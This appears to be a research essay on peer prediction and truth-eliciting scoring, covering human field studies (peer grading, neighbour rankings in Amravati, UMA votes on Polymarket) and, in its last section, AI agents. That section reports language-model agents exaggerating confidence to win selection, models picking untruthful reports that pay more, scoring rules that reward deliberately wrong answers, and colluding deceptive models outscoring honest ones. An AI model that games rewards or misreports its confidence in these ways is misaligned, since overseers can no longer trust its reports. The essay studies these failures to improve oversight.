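Both accuracy prizes made forecasts significantly better than the random prizes did, and by almost the same amount. They closed about a third of the gap to the 17 superforecasters, whose median error was −0.87. On a second measure, which also took into account the range participants gave for each quantity, forecasters scored by outcomes (−0.61) did slightly better than those scored against the panel (−0.51). Karger and colleagues had excluded 56 people who finished in under 15 minutes. That is reasonable for collecting good forecasts, but the study was testing whether payment makes people put in effort, and the exclusion removed some of those who put in the least.

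Predicting the panel of superforecasters was a much easier test than the proposed method, in which two groups predict each other. Participants knew that the superforecasters had been accurate in the past and were competing for prizes that depended on the real outcomes. The panel's forecasts therefore worked as a slightly imprecise answer key. Participants couldn't score better by guessing which lazy answer the rest of their own group would give, because their group's answers did not set the target.

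When two groups are rewarded for predicting each other's forecasts, neither group's reward depends on the outcome. To illustrate the problem, Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and who win a prize only if they all agree. Agreeing on zero, which takes no effort, is an equilibrium, but so is agreeing on 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work.

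The proposed solution supposes that Anna always works hard and that the others know somebody does. Because the prize requires everyone to agree, Bob and Charlie can then win only by working hard too. But under the recommended payment, the target is the median of the other group, and one person working hard among fifty barely moves a median. Most of the group would have to work hard, or at least expect the others to.

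Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that a forecaster who has read an important article in a little-known language has an incentive to ignore it if she thinks the other group hasn't seen it. They answer that a large team that shares information is unlikely to miss the article. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. Two friends in different groups could also agree on their answers and skip the work. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership secret to prevent this. To discourage laziness, they suggest choosing forecasters who care about their reputations and requiring them to contribute to team discussions.

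Their other study used the full method. During the pandemic, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect US Covid deaths in 2020 and 2021. The teams' estimates converged, and Karger and colleagues judged that the resulting recommendations held up well in hindsight. However, the payment rewards convergence, so the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Forecasters with this much experience and reputation might also have done careful work for a flat payment. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for long-range scenarios and for judging which measures would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, the questions on which it would be most useful but hardest to test.

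### Agreeing without reading

Graders can vary their marks without reading the essays. They can give high marks to long essays and low marks to short ones, judge by neatness, or, now, all consult the same language model. These cues take little effort to use and look the same to every grader.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, showed that graders can get around defences against uniform answers by relying on a shared cue. Suppose that half of all essays are good and half are poor, and that graders who read an essay judge it correctly 80% of the time. Two such graders will agree 68% of the time. Suppose also that half the essays are long, regardless of quality. Graders who go by length will always agree. Under the Peer Truth Serum used at EPFL, with α set at 1, answering "good" every time would pay nothing and reading would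 pay 0.68/0.50 − 1, or 0.36 per essay. Going by length would pay 1.00 and take far less time than reading.

According to Gao and colleagues, no scheme can rule this out if it uses only the graders' reports and is designed without knowledge of how honest reports would be distributed. If an effortless cue happens to follow exactly the same statistical pattern as careful grades, the scheme pays the same for both. Every grader is then better off using the cue, because careful grading takes effort.

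Some organizers can instead check part of the work. Suppose a teaching assistant who is always right regrades a random share of the essays. A grader earns $1 for matching the assistant on a checked essay and a fixed sum for an unchecked one. If reading an essay takes effort she values at 10 cents and raises her chance of being right from 50% to 80%, it increases her expected pay for a checked essay by 30 cents. Reading is then worthwhile if the assistant checks at least a third of the essays, whatever the other graders do.

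Suppose the organizer replaces the fixed sum with $1 for matching another grader. If all the others go by length, a grader who reads will match them only half the time, so she loses an average of 50 cents on every unchecked essay. She won't read unless the assistant checks at least 75% of the essays. Once the assistant checks about 68%, graders would do better if they all graded honestly than if they all went by length, but they would have to switch together. Adding peer prediction has therefore made the checks less effective, and Gao and colleagues prove that this happens with every scheme of this type that they knew of, including Robust BTS and the Peer Truth Serum.

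The proof concerns the worst case, in which graders have already found the cue and expect one another to use it. In the example, if the others all read, a grader expects to net 58 cents by reading (68 cents minus 10 for the effort) and only 50 cents by going by length. Honest grading is therefore an equilibrium under peer prediction even without checks, whereas a fixed payment without checks gives her no reason to read. Which scheme is better depends on which equilibrium people settle on, and we can't work that out from mathematics alone.

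The evidence from real graders is mixed. Gao and colleagues report that a peer-grading system that relied on spot checks and fixed rewards worked well over three years in a large class. The candy players, whom Gao had studied earlier with other colleagues, quickly found uninformative equilibria, but they saw one another's claims after every round, which graders normally don't. Huang and Fu's noun counters worked harder when rewarded for matching a peer, and peer bets produced most of the extra effort that outcome-based bets did. None of these experiments tested whether people would use an easy shared cue if given one.

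### How much checking is peer prediction worth?

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reply in *Spot Check Equivalence* that peer prediction can save a lot of checking. They measure a peer-based scheme by the share of the work an organizer would have to check to motivate people equally well. A scheme scores 1 if it is as good as checking everything and 0 if it amounts to paying at random. In earlier simulations by Zhang and Schoenebeck, peer prediction was competitive with checking 20% of the tasks if people were already working reasonably hard.

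The disagreement arises partly because the papers try to minimise different things. Gao and colleagues minimise only the number of checks, because a teacher can give bonus points freely. In the example, a bonus of $10 instead of $1 would cut the share of work that must be checked from a third to about 3%. An employer who pays real money can't raise bonuses so freely, and she can't impose large fines on the few workers she catches. Xu and colleagues therefore look for the smallest total payment that will sustain a given level of effort. That total depends on how much a little more effort raises a worker's expected score, relative to the random variation in that score. By this measure, a peer's answer on every task can be more useful than an expert's answer on a few.

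Xu and colleagues' model also lets people choose any level of effort, whereas Gao and colleagues allow only reading or not reading. But Xu and colleagues assume that workers honestly report whatever their effort reveals, and they look for a level of effort from which nobody gains by working slightly more or slightly less. Their model leaves out switching to grading by essay length, because that is neither honest reporting nor a slight change in effort. Their results are a good reason to use peer prediction with workers who are already trying, but they don't show that it would stop a class from grading by length.

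De Alfaro and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2015 that limits the number of checks without letting the whole class coordinate. Teaching assistants check a small top layer of students, and the grades those students give become the standard for the next layer, and so on down. Students in the top layer must grade accurately to earn their reward, so those in the layer below must too. Each student must know which layer she belongs to and trust that the students above her have understood the scheme.

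### Recalculating the scores of old answers

Live trials are slow and usually small, so researchers also take answers people have already given and calculate what various schemes would have paid for them. Radanovic and colleagues did this with four weeks of air pollution data for 116 places in Strasbourg. Honest reports would have earned 6.8 each on average. The average would have fallen to 2.3 if all reports had merged the four pollution levels into two, and to roughly zero if reports had been identical or random. This confirms that the formula works as intended on realistic data, but it isn't evidence of how people behave, because the researchers chose the strategies themselves.

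Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated several schemes using three million grades that students had given one another on edX, a platform for online university courses. Students would have gained relatively little from making an effort under any of these schemes, because graders disagreed so often. In the earlier example, reading earns 0.36 per essay under the Peer Truth Serum when two careful graders agree 68% of the time, but it would earn only 0.10 if they agreed 55% of the time. Multiplying the payments would increase the reward for effort, but also the part of the payment that depends on luck. Rewards varied least under a scheme called correlated agreement.

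Luck matters a great deal when the reward is a grade. An 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B, as Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) point out in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*. A student may mark three to six pieces of work for each of about ten assignments, so luck has little chance to even out. Burrell and Schoenebeck therefore examined how well each scheme's rewards would track the quality of a student's grading, in a simulated class and in four semesters of real grades.

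Most of the schemes did poorly compared with simple baselines. Those that tracked quality best were also the easiest to exploit, and a scheme's theoretical guarantee did not reliably predict how well it resisted exploitation. Adding a statistical model of how graders behave made some schemes both better at tracking quality and harder to exploit. Burrell (2023), in *Simulation-Based Approaches for Evaluating Information Elicitation Mechanisms and Information Aggregation Algorithms*, also found that correcting for each grader's estimated bias made some of these schemes much harder to exploit, but they then tracked quality somewhat less well.

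Such calculations are a sound test of fairness, which depends on whether the better grader would have received the higher reward for the grades she gave. They cannot test incentives, because the students gave those grades under their course's rules at the time, and different rewards might have made them read more carefully, copy one another or drop out. To measure resistance to exploitation, Burrell and Schoenebeck had a computer replace one student's honest grades with strategic ones and calculated how far she would have moved up the ranking. This shows how much a student could gain by gaming the scheme, but only a live trial could show whether students would notice the opportunity or take it.

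### Better answers from the same crowd

The predictions that people make under BTS can also help an organizer choose the best answer, even if nobody's pay depends on them. Suppose a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% wrongly say yes (the capital is Harrisburg). Those who say yes expect 85% of people to agree with them. Those who say no know that the mistake is common, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is then 79% yes and 21% no. Since 40% said no, more than the 21% predicted, "no" is "surprisingly popular", and the method selects it even though most people said yes.

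Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, medical images and artwork prices. It made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The advantage was smaller for events that had not happened yet. Rutchick and colleagues (2020) applied the method to American football, basketball and the 2018 midterm elections, and found it only slightly better than other ways of combining forecasts, and only among people with proven expertise. This makes sense because the method needs a minority who know both the right answer and why others will miss it, and few people know both before a football game.

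Organizers can also use peer-based scores to decide whose answers to keep or give more weight. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2021), Wang, Liu and Chen used such scores to identify good forecasters without outcome data, and the combined forecasts improved across 14 datasets. Burrell and Schoenebeck's results are less encouraging for grading, because filtering by a score that tracks quality poorly will also discard good graders. In the fitness trial, a simple rule that removed impossible values improved the data far more than the choice of payment did.

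These successes depend on answers that people gave without knowing how the organizer would use them. A forecaster who learns that only people whose forecasts resemble their peers' will be counted, or invited back, has a reason to move towards the consensus. The filter would then select for conformity, and its accuracy on old forecasts would no longer be a reliable indication of its accuracy on new ones.

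## Field use where reports decide who gets money

Graders and image labellers rarely care how their answers are used, but a shopkeeper may care a great deal if her ranking helps decide whether a grant goes to her brother or to a stranger. A payment for honesty must then be worth more to her than whatever she could achieve by lying. The proofs behind peer prediction and BTS assume that respondents care only about the payment.

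Two field cases involve people who have a stake in their own reports. Researchers in India paid small-business owners to rank their neighbours, and the betting site Polymarket lets holders of a cryptocurrency vote on who won a disputed bet.

### Ranking the neighbours in Amravati

In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) asked whether neighbours could tell a lender or charity which small businesses would make the best use of money. They recruited 1,345 business owners in nine poor neighbourhoods of Amravati, a city of about 550,000 people in Maharashtra, India. The owners earned about $2.50 a day on average and had no permanent paid employees. Many were tailors, grocers, food sellers or hairdressers.

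The researchers divided the owners into 274 groups, usually of five close neighbours, who knew one another well. Each owner sat behind a screen with a surveyor and ranked everyone in the group, including herself, on several questions. The main question was whose monthly profits would rise most after a $100 grant. About a third of the owners then received this grant by lottery.

Because the grants were assigned at random, Hussam and colleagues could compare winners with losers whom the neighbours had ranked similarly. On average, a grant raised monthly household income by 9.4% of its value and monthly business profits by about 11.4%. Among owners in the top third of the rankings, the estimates ranged from 24% to 30%. In the bottom third, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Hussam and colleagues calculate that using the rankings to choose the winners would have roughly tripled the total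 return. Each additional neighbour's report, up to the four available, improved the predictions, but adding the owner's ranking of herself did not.

Owners reported their own profits in this study, so exaggeration could also explain the result. Some owners may overstate their profits by a fixed proportion, which would make a grant appear to help them more than it does. If they also boast to their neighbours, the neighbours will rank them highly. Hussam and colleagues think this unlikely to explain much, because the rankings still predicted returns after they adjusted for the income and profits that owners had reported at the start.

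A lender could also use ordinary facts about an owner, such as education, past profits and assets. The original paper found these about as informative as the neighbours' rankings. Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings but found a coding error in this comparison. In a 2023 correction, added to the study's *Online Appendix* (2021), Hussam and colleagues conclude that the facts are the better guide if a lender can use only one of the two. The rankings are still worth collecting, because owners chosen using both earned a monthly return of 37.8% in extra profits, compared with 25.8% for those who looked most promising on the facts alone and 24.2% for those the neighbours favoured. The researchers' summary for a general audience, VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India* (2019), claimed that the rankings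 were far better than business characteristics, but the corrected results do not support this.

### What stakes did to accuracy

The researchers attached no consequences to the question about likely returns to a grant, so nobody had a reason to lie when ranking them. They tested lying on three other questions, about household income, assets, and the profits an owner would make after a grant. They told half of the groups that the answers were only for research, and the other half that whoever the group ranked highest on each question would receive extra tickets in the grant lottery.

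Hussam and colleagues measured accuracy by how many percentiles an owner's actual position rose, on average, for each percentile that her neighbours ranked her higher. Accuracy was 0.24 when nothing was at stake and 0.17 when the rankings could affect the grants, a drop of 30%. The measures of actual position were imperfect because surveyors checked that households owned the assets they listed, but relied on owners' reports of their income and forecasts of their profits.

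Ranking first on a question had little effect on who won a grant. Everyone started with 20 tickets, and the top-ranked person got only one more. In a group of five with one grant, that raised her chance of winning from 20% to 20.8%, an increase worth about 80 cents. But the owners didn't know how many tickets were on offer and may have thought the advantage was larger.

The researchers also tried two remedies. Half of the groups received Robust BTS payments, while the others got a fixed sum. Separately, half of the groups reported in public, with members sitting in a circle after each question where they could see one another's rankings. The table gives the accuracy of reports about neighbours in each of the eight combinations.

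| How the group reported | Nothing at stake | Grants at stake |
|---|---|---|
| In private, flat payment | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| In private, Robust BTS | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| In public, flat payment | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| In public, Robust BTS | 0.21 | 0.16 |

When people reported in private, the payments roughly doubled accuracy. Public reporting raised accuracy even more when no grants were at stake, but it hardly helped when they were. Hussam and colleagues suggest that an audience can make reports more or less accurate, because strangers want the truth while relatives want a favour. Combining payments with public reporting worked less well than payments alone. Neither made owners' reports about themselves more accurate.

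These figures are imprecise because each combination has only about 34 groups. The two private payment effects, 0.13 and 0.14, have standard errors of 0.07 and 0.08, so neither quite reaches the usual threshold for significance.

Hussam and colleagues conclude that payments almost entirely corrected the lying that the stakes had caused. The averages across public and private groups support this. Stakes cut the accuracy of groups on a flat payment from 0.24 to 0.13, while groups with Robust BTS payments fell only from 0.24 to 0.22. But most of the drop came from the groups that reported in public for a flat payment. In private, the stakes made little difference, and the payments helped about as much without stakes as with them. The payments in private therefore seem to have rewarded careful thinking more than they offset a motive to lie.

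The evidence on favouritism also fits poorly with the researchers' claim in VoxDev that owners favour family and friends more when grants depend on it, and that payments virtually eliminate the temptation. Owners who reported in private for a flat payment ranked relatives about 0.3 places higher than other neighbours on a five-place scale when grants were at stake, and about 0.5 places higher when nothing was. Incentive payments changed both gaps by amounts small enough to be chance. They did reduce favouritism towards close friends, but the effect was clear only when nothing was at stake. Some of the favouritism may also have been sincere, since people often think well of their relatives.

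### What the owners knew about the formula

The owners never saw the Robust BTS formula. A video told them that their pay would depend on how truthful they were, and that people who reported their true beliefs would get an extra 100 rupees on average, about two thirds of a day's wage. Hussam and colleagues thought a full explanation wasn't feasible because most of the owners had little training with numbers.

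The owners were paid personally, in private and after each question, whereas the American psychologists' honesty earned money for charity. The owners could have learned from these payments, but seven rankings gave them little opportunity. Owners paid by the formula also had to predict how others would rank each neighbour, by dividing 20 orange coins among the possible places, while those on a flat payment did not. The improvement could therefore have come from the formula, the announcement or the extra thought needed to divide the coins. Hussam and colleagues read it as evidence that accuracy responds to moderate incentives, not as evidence about the best way to provide them.

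In an earlier experiment, reported in *Paying for the Truth* (Roth and Rigol, 2016), Indian farmers reported on their neighbours, knowing that the reports would determine cash prizes. Some farmers earned money under a rule that checked their reports later, which the surveyors explained in full. Others earned it under Robust BTS, a peer-prediction rule, and the surveyors simply told them that honesty paid best. Both groups were more accurate than unpaid farmers, and about equally so. Using the farmers' stated beliefs, Roth and Rigol also estimated that honest answers would have earned the most under Robust BTS, so the surveyors' announcement was better founded than in most BTS experiments. But we would also expect equal accuracy if the farmers just believed the surveyors, so the result is little evidence about the formula's effect.

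### How token holders settle a bet

On Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. The site leaves disputes over whether it happened to UMA, a system in which holders of the UMA cryptocurrency vote on the answer. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) describes this arrangement as still in place in the autumn of 2026. Kleros and Augur, two other blockchain systems, also reward people for ending up on the winning side. Kleros draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its token, while Augur has holders stake tokens on the outcome they support.

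A Polymarket contract goes through UMA in the following steps.

1. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit.
2. Anyone can challenge the proposal within a set period, between two hours and two days. If nobody does, the outcome stands. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) puts the share of proposals that attract a challenge at about 1.5%.
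3. After a second challenge, the question goes to a vote, which takes two to four days. Holders vote in secret, and each token they have deposited counts as one vote.
4. The votes become public. Holders who voted against the winning answer lose some of their tokens.

This system is a form of output agreement in which votes are weighted by wealth. It treats minority votes as wrong because it has no other answer to compare them with. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these markets, explains that the system often works anyway because the truth is the obvious answer for strangers to converge on. But voters may be afraid to choose the truth if they see large holders backing another answer.

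In a hypothetical vote, voters use 20 million tokens, each worth $1, and the losing side forfeits 0.1% of its tokens. One voter holds 5 million. She knows that the true answer is no, but she has bought 400,000 contracts that pay $1 each if the answer is yes.

| Her vote | If "no" wins | If "yes" wins |
|---|---|---|
| No | $0 | $395,000 |
| Yes | −$5,000 | $400,000 |

Even if "yes" would have no chance without her, voting for it is worthwhile if her quarter of the votes raises its chance of winning above 1.2%. Without the contracts, she would have no reason to vote for it.

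A small holder with 1,000 tokens and no bet can't affect the result and can only try to avoid the one-dollar penalty. If she thinks "yes" is 60% likely to win, voting for it gives her the best chance of doing so, even if she believes it is false. The large holder can therefore gain allies without making a deal with anyone. Secret ballots don't prevent this, because holders can still campaign in public before the vote closes. Several people told DL News that the penalty encourages voters to follow the expected majority rather than their own judgement.

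The main protection is the value of the tokens. If a false result destroyed trust in UMA and its price fell by more than 8%, the large holder in the example would lose more on her tokens than she won on her bet. UMA's design depends on control of the vote costing more to buy than anyone could gain from it. However, a voter's loss from a fall in price depends on how many tokens she holds, so a large enough bet could outweigh it. *SoK* adds that a successful attack could lower the token's price and so make the next attack cheaper.

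### Contested markets

In March 2025, UMA voters had to settle a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Ukraine had signed nothing, but the market paid out on "yes". In *When the Oracle Is the Attack*, a post on a software vendor's blog, Antoine (2026) alleges that a token holder known as BornTooLate.eth cast 5 million votes, a quarter of the total, through three accounts. A trade-press report, *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, also calls this an attack.

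Anyone can check token holdings and votes on the blockchain, but the claim that this holder set out to falsify the result is an inference about motive. The market's title asked whether Ukraine "agrees to" a deal, not whether it would sign one, which left some room for honest disagreement. A quarter of the votes can't win alone, so many other voters must have agreed with the large holder or followed along to avoid the penalty, and we can't tell which from the result alone.

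A larger dispute later that year concerned a $237 million market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit. One trader, quoted in *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds*, admitted to betting on how UMA would vote instead of on the facts. This admission is good evidence of how one person behaved. The trader also alleged that a single large holder can decide multimillion-dollar outcomes.

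Disputes have continued in 2026. In June, traders argued over whether an interim agreement with Iran satisfied a $345 million contract that required a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Another dispute that month involved $85 million and a sale of bitcoin by the company Strategy. In December, a contract on bitcoin wallets attributed to the currency's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, went to final review after two proposals to resolve it as "yes" were challenged (EconoTimes, 2026, *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*).

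A word like "permanent" or "suit" turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question, and paying people for agreement works badly on such questions even when they have no outside bets. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) gives an example in which people should answer "high" if their evidence exceeds a set threshold. Someone whose evidence barely exceeds it thinks there is a 48% chance that another person's does too, so she does better to answer "low". Once people near the threshold do this, it effectively rises, and those just above the new threshold face the same choice. Over many questions, everyone ends up answering "low". The model describes plain output agreement among equals, so it doesn't predict how any particular token vote will go. But it suggests that voters will find it hardest to stay honest in ambiguous cases, which are the ones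 that reach them.

### Who holds the votes

Votes on UMA are highly concentrated. In late 2025, *SoK* found that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes, and the largest 13 held more than 65%, enough to pass a result. According to Outlook Money, Bloomberg later examined three years of Polymarket disputes and found that nine wallets had cast about half of all votes. Coinlive reports that more than 6,400 addresses had taken part and that the nine were on the winning side in almost every dispute. One person can own several wallets, so these figures may understate the concentration.

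Such a record doesn't show that the nine wallets are unusually accurate, because voters with half the votes will nearly always win if they vote together. These figures also don't show how often votes are unanimous, but that would be hard to interpret anyway. Voters may all agree because the answer is obvious or because they all expect the same majority.

Two newspapers looked for conflicts of interest among UMA voters and got different results. According to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, The Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts and found a voter with a financial stake in roughly one in five disputes. Barron's (2026) took a random sample of 50 disputes from a four-month period and found voters with active bets in 36 of them (72%). In all 36, their votes matched their bets. The difference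 between the two newspapers' results may come from the periods studied or from how each newspaper matched wallets to betting accounts.

Perfect agreement between votes and bets is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because honest voters could produce much of it. Someone who sincerely believes the answer is no may well bet on "no" and then vote for it. It would be stronger evidence of bias if people with bets voted differently from people without them on the same question.

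Polymarket told Barron's that economic incentives keep the process secure, because voters must deposit tokens and lose some of them for incorrect votes. But a vote counts as incorrect if it is in the minority, even if it is true, so the penalty deters a dishonest voter only when she expects to be outvoted.

The problem is growing, though most contracts never reach a vote. UMA voters settled 230 Polymarket contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier. Those 230 were under 1% of Polymarket's contracts that month, but they accounted for more than $1 billion in trading, and larger markets are more likely to end in a dispute. By June, The Defiant (2026) had counted more than 1,150 disputed markets for the year, already more than in all of 2025.

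### Local knowledge and tradable votes

The owners in Amravati knew things that a lender could not easily find out, such as which neighbours were diligent. When several people who can't confer give similar answers to such a question, their agreement is informative. UMA voters mostly have access to the same news as everyone else. They disagree about what a contract means, and they can read one another's arguments before voting, so an outsider learns much less from their agreement.

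Nobody in Amravati could buy extra reports, and peer prediction depends on this more than is obvious from its proofs. If one person could submit a quarter of the answers, the formula would often score her against herself, and she could make her own predictions come true. Replacing UMA's rule with Robust BTS would therefore not fix UMA's main weakness, which is that people can buy extra votes.

The Indian result may not hold at higher stakes, however. In the experiment, owners weighed a bonus of 100 rupees against a few extra lottery tickets. If rankings decided the whole grant, an owner could win her brother 6,000 rupees, or about 40 days' wages. The owners also learned about the exercise only after they arrived, and the screens kept them from conferring. In a regular lending programme, they would know about it in advance and could agree to rank one another highly. A peer-based payment might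 then reward them for it.

Hussam and colleagues assigned stakes and payments at random, so they can estimate the effect of each, but they observed only one session in one city. UMA, by contrast, has years of repeated use with real money, but nobody randomly assigns bets to its voters, and the disputed questions have no agreed answers to check votes against. The many unchallenged proposals don't show how well the voting works, because nobody voted on them.

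To partly check UMA's votes, an independent panel could judge a random sample of disputed contracts without knowing the bets or the result. If UMA's voters disagreed with the panel more often when large holders had money on the outcome, that would be much better evidence of corrupted votes than the controversy over any single market.

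## Which human failures are likely to recur with AI agents

There are two ways to apply a truth-eliciting score to a language model. One is to tell a trained model in the prompt that honest answers will score highest. The model then has to read the description, treat it as true and work out what to report, much as a survey respondent does. The other is to use the score as a reward in training, which doesn't require describing the score to the model. The training process scores thousands of the model's answers and adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more common.

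Most people in the earlier experiments were in the position of a model that is told how it will be scored, although a few groups also learned from what they were paid. Failures that come from misreading the instructions may therefore matter a good deal for such a model, but very little for one trained on the score. Failures that come from learning which answers score well may matter mainly in training.

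### Scores announced to a finished model

Models can't spend money, so it isn't clear what a payment means to them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, note that it is hard to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout how likely a patient was to have a condition such as heart disease, using 200 cases from each of four medical sources. In one version of the prompt, they told the models that squared error would determine the score, as it does under Brier's rule. This changed the probabilities GPT-5 and DeepSeek stated about as much as asking the same question twice did, while Llama's changed considerably more.

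The stronger models may have ignored the rule, or they may have been reporting honestly already. Yamin and colleagues also tested honesty in a way that didn't require knowing a model's beliefs. They asked the model for a diagnosis in a new conversation. If its stated probability had reflected all its information about the patient, adding the diagnosis would not have improved predictions of the patient's true condition. But it reduced the prediction error by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15% for Llama. The models' diagnoses reflected some information that their probabilities left out, though not much in the stronger models.

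Models respond strongly when a prompt states the expected payoff of each report. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) offered models three reports on the factors behind an answer: one truthful, one that understated every factor and one that overstated every factor. The truthful report had the highest expected payoff under one auditing policy, and the understated report did under another. Models that saw these figures nearly always chose the report with the highest payoff, whether or not it was truthful. Models that read only a description of the policy chose the truthful report much less often.

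Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how models report their confidence when they could gain from a false report. In each of 200 search tasks, six agents reported how confident they were that their own contribution was relevant, and the two most confident were selected. The agents ran on two sizes of Qwen3 and on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each agent first reported its confidence with nothing at stake, then reported again under announced payoffs.

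When the payoff depended only on being selected, the agents raised their reports by 22 percentage points on average, and 95.8% of those that could exaggerate their way above the cutoff did so. Adding a payment based on the Brier score cut the increase to 7 points, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff. Zhou and colleagues explain that such a payment can't fully solve the problem because selection brings a fixed benefit, while a small exaggeration lowers the expected payment only by the square of its size. If selection is worth 10 cents and the score is on a scale of one dollar, an agent gains from exaggerating by up to about 31 points if that gets it selected.

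Other experiments suggest that honesty depends heavily on the model. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a bidding mechanism in which an honest bid is always the best strategy. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly what the item was worth to it in all 30 runs, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one of 30, bidding between 75 and 100 for an item worth 90. But when Yamin and colleagues announced a scoring rule, Llama 4 Scout changed its probabilities more than any other model they tested, so a perfect record on one task is weak evidence of honesty on another.

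Models can also hurt their own results by misreporting. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents ranked possible partners and a mechanism paired them. Agents that misreported usually got a better partner under one mechanism that can reward a false ranking, but often ended up worse off under another.

### Proper scoring rules as a training reward

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess then costs nothing, so the model has no reason to express doubt. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposed having the model state its confidence q along with its answer, and subtracting a Brier penalty. The reward becomes

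1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right

−q² if it is wrong

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p² − (p − q)²

The model therefore does best to state its true confidence. It also does best to give the most probable answer, because p² is larger for answers that are more likely to be right.

The second property does not hold for every proper scoring rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the logarithmic rule could teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose. If the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, an honest report earns 0.5 for correctness on average but loses 0.69 on the logarithmic score, for a total of −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero scores higher, at exactly zero.

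These rewards can improve calibration in practice. *SanSi* (2026) trained a small decision model three times with a reward of this type and three times with a standard method that learns directly from the correct answers. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller with the reward each time (for example, 0.071 against 0.100), while accuracy was about the same. But *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested a wider family of rewards that combine correctness with confidence, and under some of them models learned to misstate their confidence for more reward on practical datasets. A proper scoring rule no longer guarantees that honest reporting is the best strategy once a developer adds another reward that depends on the same report, as happened when Zhou and colleagues added selection.

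### A weak model that scores stronger ones

All these rewards need an answer key. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to do without one. Several participant models answer the same question, and they take turns in two roles, the source and the target. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without help and then after reading the source's answer. The source's score is

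ln(probability with the source's answer ÷ probability without it)

The source earns 0.69 if its answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 40%, and loses 0.69 if its answer lowers the estimate from 20% to 10%. The idea is that someone who understands a question can help others predict even less informed people's mistakes, whereas a misleading answer makes prediction harder.

In the main experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then had four copies of the original model, one of which was told to deceive, answer questions from 85 fields. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. The researchers then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair, which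 restored most of the lost accuracy. Training on verdicts from a model that judged the answers directly worked less well, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters. The same training barely changed an undamaged model.

Qiu and colleagues also compared how well judges and peer prediction tell honest answers from deceptive ones. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the expert's size. Their explanation is that a strong expert can work out the answer alone and learns little from the source, whereas a weak expert has to rely on it.

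This advantage disappears when the expert is large. In another test, participant models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters answered questions, and Qiu and colleagues calculated how closely each method's scores tracked correctness.

| Size of the expert or judge | Correlation, peer prediction | Correlation, direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
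| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with right-or-wrong answers are always fairly low, but that doesn't explain negative correlations. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 across fields of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Anyone using the method would need some questions with known answers to choose an expert and to find out where the scores can be trusted.

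The theorems show only that one participant can't expect to gain by deceiving while the others are honest. They don't cover a group that deceives together, and protection against such groups depends on the choice of expert. When Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceivers among four copies, an expert with 7 billion parameters gave the deceivers higher scores once they made up half the group. With an expert of 360 million parameters, a copy that switched from honesty to deception would on the whole have lowered its own score, even when the others were deceiving.

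### The Bayesian Truth Serum as a training reward

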